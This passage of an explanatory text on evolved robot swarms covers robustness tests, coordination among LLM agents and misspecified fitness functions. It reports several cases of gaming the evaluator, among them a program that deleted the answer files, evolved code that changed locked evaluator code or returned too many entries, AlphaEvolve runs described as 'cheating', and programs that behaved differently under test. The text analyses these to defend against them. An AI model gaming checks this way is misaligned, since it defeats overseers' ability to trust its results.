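The table gives the average reward at each noise level and, in brackets, the share of the noise-free reward that remained. The noise-free scores come from the training corridor, but these tests used more starting formations than the search did and let robots continue after a collision.

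| Noise | Laser rule | CEM policy | CMA-ES policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,828 | 4,673 | 4,588 |
| 5% | 5,306 (91%) | 4,221 (90%) | 3,143 (69%) |
| 10% | 4,174 (72%) | 3,723 (80%) | 1,632 (36%) |
| 15% | 4,017 (69%) | 4,100 (88%) | 536 (12%) |

With 10% noise, the CEM policy kept a larger share of its reward than the laser rule but still earned about 450 points less. A comparison needs both the share kept and the reward itself, because choosing by share alone would have picked the lower-earning policy here, and a high reward in training conditions may not last.

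The comparison also depends on the score used. With the same 10% noise, the evolved CEM policy visited 20.7 sectors and the laser rule 19.8, a statistically significant lead. At 15%, the CEM policy was slightly ahead in reward as well, but its reward had risen with the noise. More noise is unlikely to have helped, so the averages probably vary considerably between batches of runs, and a 2% lead is weak evidence that one policy is better.

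The CMA-ES policy's weakness did not show in tests without noise, where its reward was within 2% of the CEM policy's. With 15% noise, it lost 88% of that reward and its coverage fell to 9.8 sectors. Díez and Aznar explain that this policy already turned more often without noise, and that noise made it turn even more, until some robots were rotating on the spot. The distance the group travelled fell from 158 metres to 90. The CEM policy strongly favoured driving forward and continued to do so when its images were poor.

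The difficulty of 10% noise also differs between the two sensors. The noise affected individual pixels of the camera image, and some of it may have averaged out when the image was compressed to 32 numbers. A dirty lens, which blurs many neighbouring pixels, could do more harm than these tests suggest.

### New layouts

A policy can fail in a new building if it has adapted to the shape of its training course, as the evolved LEGO robots' policies probably had. Díez and Aznar tested their policies, without further training, in three simulated corridors larger than the original. The table shows the average share of sectors that at least one robot visited.

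| Layout | Sectors | Laser rule | CEM policy | CMA-ES policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | 22 | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| Corridor with a corner | 26 | 96% | 83% | 71% |
| Corridor with an intersection | 30 | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| Corridor with a narrow passage | 33 | 95% | 68% | 40% |

The laser rule was significantly better than the CEM policy in the layout with a corner and the one with a narrow passage, but the two did not differ significantly at the intersection. Díez and Aznar conclude that their best camera policy explores about as well as the laser method, which holds in the corridor where the policy evolved but in only one of the three new corridors.

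The larger layouts gave the robots more ground to cover in the same time, which might explain some of the loss. But the laser rule still covered 95% of the largest of the four layouts, the one with the narrow passage. The CMA-ES policy did worst there because robots have to drive straight to get through the passage, and its robots kept turning.

These results also show that the share kept can be misleading. In the layout with the narrow passage, the CEM policy earned 6,134 points, or 131% of its reward in the original corridor, but the part of the building it explored fell from 93% to 68%. The policy is rewarded for driving forward, and a larger building has more room for that. The ratio is meaningful only if a given score represents the same achievement in both conditions and a score of zero means that the group achieved nothing. In the blimps' task of surrounding a target, all the scores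 were negative, so a policy whose score became twice as negative would appear to keep 200%.

### More or fewer robots

A larger group can produce situations that never arose in training, such as a queue at a doorway. Designed policies can fail for the same reason, as the planned spirals did when foraging robots crowded the nest. A policy that relies on frequent encounters can also fail in a smaller group, where agents meet less often. Ericksen and colleagues avoided the issue by evolving a separate network for each group size, and Duarte and colleagues varied the number of boats during evolution.

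Díez and Aznar evolved their policies with four robots and then tested them with two, eight and sixteen. They ran these tests only in the layout with the narrow passage, so the results combine a change in group size with a change of building.

| Robots | Laser rule, sectors of 33 | CEM policy, sectors of 33 | CEM policy, time with robots in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.6 | 18.2 | 0.13% |
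| 4 | 31.2 | 22.5 | 0.78% |
| 8 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 4.35% |
| 16 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 15.95% |

The CEM policy still worked when the group's size changed. Half as many robots visited 81% as many sectors, and sixteen robots visited more than four did. The reward per robot stayed between about 1,480 and 1,530 points at every size.

The time with a collision rose by a factor of about 20 when the group grew from four robots to sixteen. The number of pairs of robots also rose 20-fold, from six to 120, so any two robots seem to have avoided each other about as well in the large group as in the small one. This fits a policy that reacts only to what is in front of a camera, since a robot in a larger group often sees much the same kind of image. But a user who has to repair the robots cares about the total number of collisions, which rises much faster than the coverage.

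Extra robots did not make up for the CEM policy's weakness in the new building. Sixteen robots with that policy visited slightly fewer sectors than two with the laser rule. The gap between the two methods narrowed from 10.4 sectors with two robots to 5.2 with sixteen, which Díez and Aznar describe as promising. However, this is partly because the laser groups reached the maximum of 33 sectors, so they could gain only 4.4, while the CEM groups gained 9.5 and were still below the maximum.

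### Robots that fail

A group that starts with two robots has an easier task than one that starts with four and loses two. A broken robot may block a corridor or leave a gap in a chain that was relaying messages. The remaining robots then have to adapt, and a policy trained without failures may not enable them to.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, disabled robots partway through simulated tasks. Their system, PhySwarm, is a useful contrast to evolved groups because its policy is learned through reinforcement learning. Within a movement model written by people, a neural network learns to adjust how strongly each robot responds to different attractions, how far the robots spread out, and how readily they switch roles.

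In the foraging task, the group kept delivering food after the failures, but more slowly. In the second task, robots had to keep a circular formation, squeeze through a corridor and form the circle again. The error in the circle's shape rose after the failures, then fell as the remaining robots rearranged themselves. In the third task, robots searched for a target while some of them relayed messages back to a base. Jin and colleagues measured algebraic connectivity, which is zero when a network has split into separate parts. It dropped after the failures but stayed above zero, so the network stayed connected. No robot had a permanent role, so a searcher could replace a lost relay.

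PhySwarm also did better than designed policies on all three tasks. For foraging and rescue, these were finite-state machines, which switch between fixed behaviours according to written rules. For formation, the policy was a potential field, which pulls robots towards goals and pushes them away from obstacles. But in the main results, Jin and colleagues present the failures separately from this comparison, so PhySwarm's recovery is no evidence that the designed groups would have recovered less well. Jin and colleagues also warn that PhySwarm becomes less reliable in very small or scattered groups, because it depends on an estimate of how densely robots fill the space. Losing robots can therefore make the information that the remaining robots use to reorganise less reliable.

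In the corridor experiments, Díez and Aznar tested a harsher form of failure, in which any robot that collided stopped for good and became an obstacle for the others. The CEM policy's coverage fell from 20.4 sectors to 11.5, while the CMA-ES policy's fell from 19.4 to 13.6, which put the CMA-ES policy ahead. The CEM policy's tendency to drive forward had helped it under noise only because robots could recover from the collisions it caused.

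### What redundancy cannot fix

Swarms are considered robust partly because they are redundant, meaning they have more robots than they need. This reasoning holds when robots fail independently.

Suppose a task needs 15 working robots and each robot has an independent 10% chance of breaking down. If the group starts with 20, the chance that fewer than 15 survive is about 1.1%. Starting with 25 reduces that chance roughly a thousandfold, to about 0.001%.

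Now suppose that there is also a 5% chance of meeting a situation that the policy handles badly, such as a glass wall that it treats as open space. In a homogeneous group, every robot makes the same mistake. If $q$ is the chance of meeting such a situation and $k$ is the number of robots that the task needs, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = q + (1-q)\,P(\text{fewer than } k \text{ robots survive})$$

With 20 robots, the chance of failure is now about 6.1%. With 25, it is 5.0%, and adding more robots cannot reduce it further. Real groups may do a little better, because some members may never reach the glass wall. A test that removes a few robots at random measures only the breakdowns, so it cannot be used to estimate $q$.

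Adding robots helped to compensate for a weakness shared by all the robots with the CMA-ES policy, but it took four times as many. In the layout with the narrow passage, four robots with this policy visited 13.2 sectors. Sixteen visited 22.6, about as many as four robots with the CEM policy, and at least two of the sixteen were in collision 35% of the time.

Identical robots can also get in each other's way because they respond alike. If two meet head-on in a narrow corridor and receive mirror-image views, a rule such as "wait until the other moves" can leave both waiting indefinitely. Díez and Aznar report that their groups cleared such jams without help, and suggest this is because no two robots ever see exactly the same picture, so their actions soon diverge. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how often jams occurred or how long they lasted.

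One remedy for shared faults is to give the robots different policies, so that a situation that makes one fail may not make them all fail. Neupane and Goodrich's mixed groups outperformed groups whose robots all had the same policy. However, robots with different policies still have to understand one another.

### Unfamiliar team-mates

Tests of a homogeneous group always pair a policy with copies of itself, which researchers call self-play. Copies can rely on a convention that no other policy shares. If a flashing light means "food here" in one group and "stay away" in another, each group can work well alone but fail when the two are mixed. This could happen when an owner replaces half of an old fleet, or when two organisations send robots to the same disaster.

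In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with language-model agents rather than evolved robots. "Zero-shot" means that the partners have had no earlier contact. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. She can also end the game for a gain of 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for a gain of 0.5.

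If both players know that "light on" means "cat", they score 10 every time. But "light on" could equally well mean "dog", and two players with opposite conventions score −10. Removing the wall scores 5 with any partner who guesses what he sees. Signalling therefore scores twice as much as removing the wall in self-play, but averages 0 with strangers who are equally likely to use either convention. Ending the game immediately gives the same score with any partner, but that score is only 1.

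The test for this is cross-play, which pairs policies that different developers or separate training runs produced. If $S_{AB}$ is the average score when policy $A$ plays Alice and policy $B$ plays Bob, the cross-play score covers both ways of assigning the roles:

$$\text{cross-play score} = \frac{S_{AB} + S_{BA}}{2}$$

Pairs of different language models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it worked well with itself. In one failed game, its partner GPT-5.2 decided that the natural meaning was "dog". Agents that wrote their policies as programs had similar trouble. Many relied on what they took to be alphabetical order, with "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used "light on" for "cat". Many others read off and on as 0 and 1, which made "light off" mean "cat". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund*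 (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Even copies did not always share a convention. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%, and it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Evolved copies are safer in this respect because selection favours groups whose members respond usefully to each other's signals, but this selection does nothing to make those signals intelligible to agents outside the group.

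Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents a short set of shared principles, the most important being to avoid arbitrary conventions. The language models now consistently removed the wall and earned 5. The principles reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, although these games were between copies of the same model.

They also evolved a set of principles. A language model repeatedly rewrote the text, and the search used cross-play as the fitness, favouring versions that helped separately written programs work together in two of the games. The evolved principles were about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten ones. They led to higher scores than the handwritten ones when Grok 4.1 Fast played with copies of itself, but the gains in cross-play between different models were modest.

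A similar test would be easy to set up for robots. Two of the four robots in the corridor could run the CEM policy and the other two the CMA-ES policy. These robots don't exchange signals, so their policies may conflict over little except how to pass one another. The risk is greater for groups that evolve a way of communicating. To reduce it, a search could score each candidate partly on runs with robots from other searches, though this would require more simulation and might reduce performance among copies. It might also make the robots too cautious. The handwritten principles led the language models to keep choosing the safe option even in games where the partners could have worked out a convention as they played.

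## Can the score reward something other than what was wanted?

Even in the conditions it evolved in, a group can earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The fitness function is only a stand-in for their wish, and anything it leaves out has no influence on which policies survive. A function that gives high scores to behaviour its authors did not want is misspecified. (This differs from misgeneralisation, in which a policy behaves as wanted in training and pursues the wrong aim in new conditions.)

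### How selection finds the errors in a score

The score of a policy $\pi$ can be split into two parts:

$$S(\pi) = V(\pi) + E(\pi)$$

Here $V$ is what the group's behaviour is worth to the people who set the task, in the same units as the score. $E$ is the error, the amount by which the formula overrates that behaviour. A test on real robots can expose a simulator's errors, but it does not expose $E$ if the researchers score the robots with the same formula.

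Like a simulator's errors, $E$ can make up half of the winner's lead if it varies as widely as $V$. This wastes effort, but a longer search usually still raises $V$. The outcome is worse when a few candidates gain a lot from a fault in the formula. Suppose $V$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault worth 10 extra points, and $E$ is zero for the rest. The search draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

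| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one exploits the fault | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 11.5 | 1.5 |

Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 more than triples the winning score, but the winner does the intended task less well. Among 100 candidates, the winner is usually the one that does the task best. Among 10,000, about ten exploit the fault in the score, and the winner is whichever of those ten does the task best.

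Evolution also copies the candidates that score highest. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. The trick that inflated its score then spreads through the population, and the rest of the search becomes effectively meaningless.

### A search party that doesn't search

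The entropy score for coverage rewards the wrong thing if the purpose is to find survivors. It depends only on where the blimps are at the end, so twenty blimps parked across all sixteen squares can reach the maximum of 2.718 whether or not they searched on the way.

Suppose each blimp can inspect a circle around itself with a tenth of the area of a square. Together, the parked blimps can see at most $20 \times 0.1 / 16 = 12.5\%$ of the arena. Another group lines up along one wall, with five blimps in each of the four squares there, and sweeps across to the opposite wall. Each circle is about 0.36 of a square wide, so five side by side cover the width of a square, and the group inspects the entire arena. It finishes with five blimps in each of four squares and scores $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, about half as much as the parked group, so an evolutionary search that compared the two would keep the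 parked one.

The size of the error depends on the blimps' equipment. If each blimp could see its whole square, the parked group would have inspected everything, and entropy would be a reasonable measure.

Scoring the share of the arena inspected would fix this fault but could introduce another. For example, it would give no credit for staying with a survivor.

### Wall climbing depends on a sensing fault

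The wall-climbing task grew out of an unplanned behaviour. Rajbhandari and Sofge, citing a paper on real-world blimps, report that in earlier research a swarm crossed a wall much taller than the altitude the blimps were supposed to hold. Each blimp measures its height with an ultrasound sensor. When blimps collided, the sensor on the upper blimp detected the lower one as the floor, so the upper blimp rose to its assigned height above it. In a stack of three, the top blimp could pass over the wall.

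The same sensor could also register the wall as the floor. With a wide sensing angle, a blimp next to the wall detected it and climbed over alone. Rajbhandari and Sofge wanted the blimps to cooperate, but the fitness function counts the blimps that get across, so it would not have distinguished stacking from solo climbing. Solo climbing might even have scored higher, because a group that has to stack leaves its last members behind. The researchers kept the function and narrowed the simulated sensor's angle until only a stack could cross.

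A behaviour can therefore be wanted and still depend on a fault. The blimps do what the task requires, but they would stop climbing if an engineer improved the height sensor so that it ignored other blimps. The designed policy would fail too, because it also works by making blimps pile up. The number of blimps over the wall shows whether the group does what people want, but not whether it will continue to do so after a repair.

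### Unintended solutions in digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people who ran them. Several of the searches involved more than one agent.

In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network evolved by selecting for wins. It won many matches, which turned out to be because it had evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

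NERO is a video game in which players train groups of evolving robots, for example by placing walls so that the robots learn to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. This was visible on screen, and the developers traced it to a little-known bug in the game engine. After they fixed it, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

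In the third case, many competing programs shared one evaluator. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the evaluator gave every program a perfect score.

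These stories show that such failures happen but not how often, since Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. They believe the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. Published results are a poor guide to how often this happens, because papers usually describe only the final, successful experiment. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) say in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that much past work in their field concealed how laborious it was to find a fitness function that gave good results.

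### Recent cases with robots and programs

Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, gave three simulated wheeled robots the task of moving as fast as possible and rewarded their average forward speed. They trained the policies by reinforcement learning, not evolution. The robots usually drove in circles, some almost turning on the spot, because a robot that stops to turn at a wall loses reward. Circling literally satisfies the instruction, but when a person demonstrated the same task, the robots travelled all over the arena.

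Another of Kraus and Kuckling's formulas shows how a small mistake can misspecify a task. The robots had to keep an average speed $\bar v$ close to 0.1 metres a second, but the printed reward is $|0.1 - \bar v|$, which is highest when the group misses the target by the most. Kraus and Kuckling describe deviations as penalties, so the text is probably just missing a minus sign. In a program, the same mistake would train robots to avoid the target speed.

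Díez and Aznar anticipated a similar problem with their camera-guided robots. According to *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, they set the reward weights by trial and error in a pilot phase and gave turning much less reward than driving forward to prevent unintended policies. If both had earned the same, a robot could have collected the full reward by spinning in an empty spot.

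Searches in which language models rewrite programs have similar problems. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two. A language model keeps a store of data about the text it has already processed, and an eviction policy selects which entries to delete when the store has to shrink. The policy should return a fixed number of entries to keep. Two evolved policies returned all of them, and the evaluator didn't check the number, so it tested them as if they had met the limit. The researchers found this with a probe that checked which entries the policies kept. In the other case, a high score late in a search came from a change to code that was supposed to be locked, and the researchers discarded the result.

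*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports similar tricks from interviews with users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. One user's program created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Another user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". These interviews, like the anecdotes from Lehman and colleagues, don't give a failure rate, but the paper describes reward hacking as a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments.

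### Patching the score

The usual response is to find the fault, correct the formula and search again. This often works, but the new formula can also have a fault. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some now seemed to jump almost ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that they were long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

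Researchers can also protect the evaluator. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for programs that train a small language model as quickly as possible. On every run, the evaluator sets the training data, test data and text sequence length, overriding any changes a program has made to them. With these guards, a search through about 900 programs reduced the best training time from 175.2 seconds to 172.7. The guards cover only the settings that someone thought to protect, and some programs still gained reward by changing the core scientific logic.

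A third approach is to check the candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a system in which a second coding agent reads each program that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that fail this check can't become parents of new programs. The AlphaEvolve users had a related tool, a critique of the experiment before the search began. It caught common loopholes, but others appeared during the search.

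However, a check also affects which candidates survive, so selection can favour those that evade it. This happened to Charles Ofria, another of Lehman's co-authors, who studied self-copying programs and wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. After a while, copying speeds rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs as varied as those outside the test. Some programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, so they could pass the test by chance and copy faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment.

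### Keeping several objectives apart

Tasks often have several aims, such as speed and safety, and a fitness function has to combine them into one number. Trianni and López-Ibáñez tested a search that scores each aim separately. It discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The search ends with a set of candidates that make different trade-offs, and a person picks one.

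In their first experiment, a single simulated robot had to travel round a looping maze. They used a well-known fitness function:

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Omega(t)\,\Phi(t)$$

$\Omega$ is high when both wheels turn fast and at the same speed, and $\Phi$ is high when nothing is close to the robot. The evolved robots drove fast and turned quickly away from walls, but they always turned in the same direction. The maze has both left and right turns, so the robots became trapped in part of it. Every policy evolved with this function visited less than 20% of the maze.

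When Trianni and López-Ibáñez treated $\Omega$ and $\Phi$ as separate objectives, many of the resulting policies followed the walls instead. These robots gave up some speed to keep a constant distance from the wall, but they explored the maze very well. The search also produced robots that moved fast without avoiding obstacles and robots that avoided walls but didn't navigate, so someone still had to choose among the policies. Neither objective measured exploration, and separating them only kept the wall-followers in the population long enough for the researchers to measure how much of the maze these robots visited. In a simulator, the researchers could have used that measure as the score from the start, but they used only information a real robot would have, as in the original study.

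The second experiment used ten robots that had to move together as a flock. With one combined score, the formula was

$$F = \gamma F_m + (1-\gamma) F_c$$

where $F_m$ measures how far the group's centre travels, $F_c$ measures how close together the robots are at the end, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. Many searches produced tightly packed groups that did not move. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.5 and that a motionless group has $F_m = 0$ and $F_c = 0.9$, for a score of 0.45. A mutation that gets it moving but loosens the formation might give $F_m = 0.2$ and $F_c = 0.6$, for a score of 0.40. The search would reject it, even though it is a step towards flocking. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.8 would reverse this particular comparison, but Trianni and López-Ibáñez still obtained some motionless groups at that setting. With separate objectives, every search found groups that were reasonably good at both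 moving and staying together.

Adding more objectives makes the final choice harder. If 100 candidates vary independently on each objective, on average about 5 of them remain undominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Trianni and López-Ibáñez acknowledge this problem. They also answer the complaint that the final choice is arbitrary by pointing out that the designer picks from a limited set after seeing the trade-offs, instead of guessing the weights beforehand. That is a fair reply for aims that somebody has listed. For the blimps, separate objectives for entropy and collisions might produce groups that park more safely, but neither objective favours searching.

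### Scoring only the outcome

Another remedy is to reward only the result. An explicit fitness function rewards particular behaviours, such as approaching a partner, while an implicit one measures only how well the group did. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, used an implicit function to study whether simulated e-puck robots would evolve to communicate. Two robots had to find a patch of food that they could detect only by driving onto it. Each could send a signal whose direction the other could sense. Fitness was the share of time the robots spent on the food.

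In a small arena, three independent searches produced pairs of robots that scored similarly but used the signal differently. One pair used it to indicate the food, another signalled constantly as a beacon, and the third did not use it. When given a compass that pointed to the food, the robots stopped using the signal, though Montes-Gonzalez ran only one search with the compass. A bonus for signalling would have hidden these differences, because robots might have signalled just to collect it.

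Scoring the outcome reduces the risk of rewarding a method that doesn't help, but designers can still choose the wrong outcome to score. The score can also leave them unsure how their policies differ. Montes-Gonzalez's three policies looked equally good in the small arena, but the one that used its signal to indicate food coped best when he enlarged the arena.

The other drawback, called the bootstrap problem, is that random policies may never achieve the outcome. Trianni and López-Ibáñez had six robots switch off 18 beacons, each of which went out only when enough robots were beside it at once. Searches that scored only the number of beacons switched off did well when a beacon needed two robots, despite some slow starts, but most stayed near zero when it needed three. When the researchers added the number of beacons each robot visited as a separate objective, every search found a satisfactory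 policy. A robot that visits beacons without ever waiting can't help to switch one off, but because the objectives were separate, the researchers could still choose the final policy by the number switched off.

A search can also do without a task score. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2025) uses novelty search alone to find swarm behaviours. The search then has no task score to exploit, but a person who wants the robots to do a job has to recognise a suitable behaviour among the results.

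### Learning from demonstrations

People can often show what they want more easily than they can write a formula for it, but one person can't steer every robot in a swarm at once. Kraus and Kuckling built a tool that lets a person give simple commands, such as "stop", "come here" or "move at random", to selected robots or to any robot that enters a marked zone. For each of six tasks, they gave five 51-second demonstrations with three simulated robots and refined them until they were satisfied.

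The method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains two neural networks against each other. The first, the discriminator, receives an action and 23 numbers that describe the whole group, and classifies them as coming from a demonstration or from the policy being trained. The 23 numbers cover the robots' average speed, their distance from the group's centre, how recently a robot visited each of 16 tiles, and their movements between coloured patches on the floor. The second network is the policy. It receives only one robot's own sensor readings, and training rewards it when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a demonstration.

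Kraus and Kuckling also wrote a reward function for each task to measure how well the policies had learned. The table shows the simulation results for policies that learned from human demonstrations.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Stand still | Matched the demonstrations |
| Move at full speed | Scored higher than the demonstrations |
| Hold a speed of 0.1 metres a second | Scored below the demonstrations and apparently below untrained policies |
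| Gather | Better than untrained policies but worse than the demonstrations |
| Spread out | Slightly better than untrained policies |
| Forage | Far below the demonstrations |

The full-speed task shows why this approach is attractive. In the human demonstration, the robots drove all over the arena, and the policies that learned from it did too, although the written reward didn't require it. Policies that learned from robots driving in tight circles also produced tight circles.

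The gathering task shows how a demonstration can teach the wrong behaviour. The person brought the robots together quickly and then left them there, so most of the recording showed robots standing still. The policies mainly learned to keep the robots still, and their scores depended largely on where the robots started.

In foraging, the demonstrator could see the whole arena and used marked zones as way points to guide the robots between the two patches. The robots could not do this themselves, because each sensed only its own speed, the colour of the floor beneath it, collisions, and neighbours within two metres. The discriminator could easily distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, so small improvements in the policy brought no reward, which is again the bootstrap problem. Robots with trained policies moved faster than those with untrained ones, but still at random,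 and picked up items by accident.

Kraus and Kuckling then ran the policies for the other five tasks on three real robots, once each. The behaviours remained recognisable except for one policy, which gathered the robots when it should have spread them out. A safety routine that turned robots away from obstacles lowered the scores in some tasks but seemed to help in the constant-speed task.

Even with demonstrations, somebody has to decide what matters when choosing the discriminator's input features. Kraus and Kuckling believe that their hand-picked features partly explain the poor imitation. These features leave out collisions, for example, so a policy could bump into things more often than the demonstrator did and still match the features. They also mention earlier methods that asked people only for the robots' final positions. For a search party, such a demonstration would have the same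 fault as the entropy score, because it wouldn't show whether anyone had searched.

### What a person watching can catch

People who design policies by hand also tune them to a score. The students in Francesca and colleagues' study could check theirs in the simulator as often as they liked, and a rule that someone adjusts until its score stops rising can also exploit a fault. But designers watch the group as they work and can reject a version that looks wrong, even if it scores well. They also wrote the rule, so they have some idea why it works. An evolutionary search may test and discard thousands of candidates without anyone looking at them. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to watch their evolved solutions regularly, which is how Krcah found his toppling creatures.

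An observer can catch a fault only if it is visible and they recognise it as wrong. Blimps parked across an arena look like a success to someone thinking about coverage. In Mitri and colleagues' experiments with competing robots, some robots still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, which hid the light from the others. Someone who only counted flashes near the food would have concluded that the robots were sharing its position. The faulty eviction policies for language models had no visible behaviour, so the researchers needed a probe to find out what they returned.

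Rare faults are easy to miss as well. If a group does something dangerous in one run out of 50, a person who watches ten runs has an 18% chance of seeing it. They would have to watch about 150 runs to have a 95% chance.

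## What does matching or beating a designed policy show about the evolved one's aim?

When an evolved group does as well as a group that somebody programmed, it is tempting to conclude that it does what its designers intended. The argument has three premises:

1. The designed policy does what its author intended.
2. The evolved policy matches it in tests.
3. The tests cover the conditions in which people will use the robots.

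Rajbhandari and Sofge wrote their designed policies "in order to exhibit the emergent behaviors we desire". After comparing scores in the coverage task, they conclude, roughly, that evolution found a local behaviour close to the one they wanted for search and rescue. But any of their premises could be false, and a close match in tests may not show what the evolved robots will do elsewhere.

### A designed policy is only an attempt

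People who write a policy usually know what they want, but the policy may not produce it. Rajbhandari and Sofge expected their rule, "move away from your closest neighbours", to spread the robots evenly. On the wheeled robots, it seemed to favour the edges of the arena. An evolved policy that matched the rule exactly would have had the same fault, but the match would have counted as a success.

The blimps' designed policy spread them out well, but neither it nor the entropy formula includes anything about looking for survivors or staying with one. When the same people write both the formula and the designed policy, they can easily make the same oversight in both, so comparing the evolved policy with the designed one won't reveal it.

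A designed policy still has one advantage as a standard: its author can explain it, including whether the robots at the edges were part of the plan. The evolved policy has no author who could explain it, because nobody planned it.

### Four kinds of match

Two policies can match in their scores, in the pattern the group forms, in the rule each robot seems to follow, or in their response to every possible input. Each kind of match is stronger evidence than the one before.

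A matching score is weak evidence of the evolved policy's aim because very different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, five blimps in each of the four central squares have the same entropy as five in each of the four corner squares, although the first group has hardly left its starting area.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case with four agents trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. It can see the previous actions of two of them, and the team's reward is the share of predictions that are correct. Agents trained together scored 9.6 or more, close to the optimum. "Blind" agents, trained without any observations, still scored about 9. Both kinds had settled on simple conventions about which actions to take,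 so they could predict one another without using observations.

Agents could score near the optimum without observing and predicting each other, although the task was meant to require this. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with agents that followed fixed policies, scores roughly halved for sighted and blind agents alike. They also trained new agents with partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. No convention could work with these partners, and networks with memory learned to identify the cycle from their observations. The networks were therefore capable of the intended behaviour when a task required it.

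Agents trained with the same partners don't always come to depend on them. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) studied teams of simulated observers and drones. Agents that had trained independently with one set of partners did about as well with new team-mates as agents that had trained with many partners in rotation. A good team score can therefore reflect general skill or a convention that works only with familiar partners, and testing the agents with new partners shows which.

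A matching group pattern is better evidence of the evolved policy's aim than a matching score, but different rules can produce the same pattern. Both groups of wheeled robots spread out, but the designed ones steer away from their closest neighbours, while the evolved ones spin and reverse when the proximity sensor detects a robot in front. If the proximity sensors failed and always reported clear space, the evolved robots might never reverse and might stay bunched near the centre, while the designed policy could carry on using its other readings.

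The evolved blimps also seem to match the designed ones in the rule each blimp follows, since they too appeared to move away from close neighbours. This gives some reason to expect similar behaviour in a slightly larger arena or with a few more blimps. However, "move away from close neighbours" is Rajbhandari and Sofge's summary of what they saw, and they use it for the evolved wheeled robots as well. Whether two policies count as following the same rule depends on how detailed the description is. This one leaves out, for instance, what a blimp does when it has equally close neighbours on both sides.

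If two policies without memory gave the same response to every possible input, they would behave identically in any environment, given the same robots and sensors. Test runs can't establish that two policies match on every input. Even if each of a blimp's eight distance readings could take only ten values, there would be 100 million combinations, and most of them might never occur in the arena.

Checking every situation that can occur in training isn't enough either. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to copy the same expert. They used a model checker, software that works out every state a policy can reach and the probability of each transition, to find networks that behaved identically in the environment. Some of these networks still differed in which inputs influenced their choices most.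 When the researchers changed the environment, combining the networks' choices was more robust than relying on a single network. The networks must have disagreed in the new conditions, because combining policies that always agree would change nothing.

### Two policies with identical training runs

A simple example shows how policies can agree throughout training and then part. Two robots have to get as far apart as possible in a corridor 12 metres long. Each can sense the other robot and the walls, and a safety routine stops it one metre from any wall. In every training run, one robot starts between 2 and 5 metres from the left end and the other between 7 and 10 metres. Compare these policies:

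- **Avoid neighbours:** drive away from the other robot.
- **Find a free wall:** drive to the nearest wall that has no other robot in front of it.

With either policy, the left robot drives left and stops at 1 metre, and the right robot drives right and stops at 11 metres. Each robot moves the same way under both policies at every step, from every starting position.

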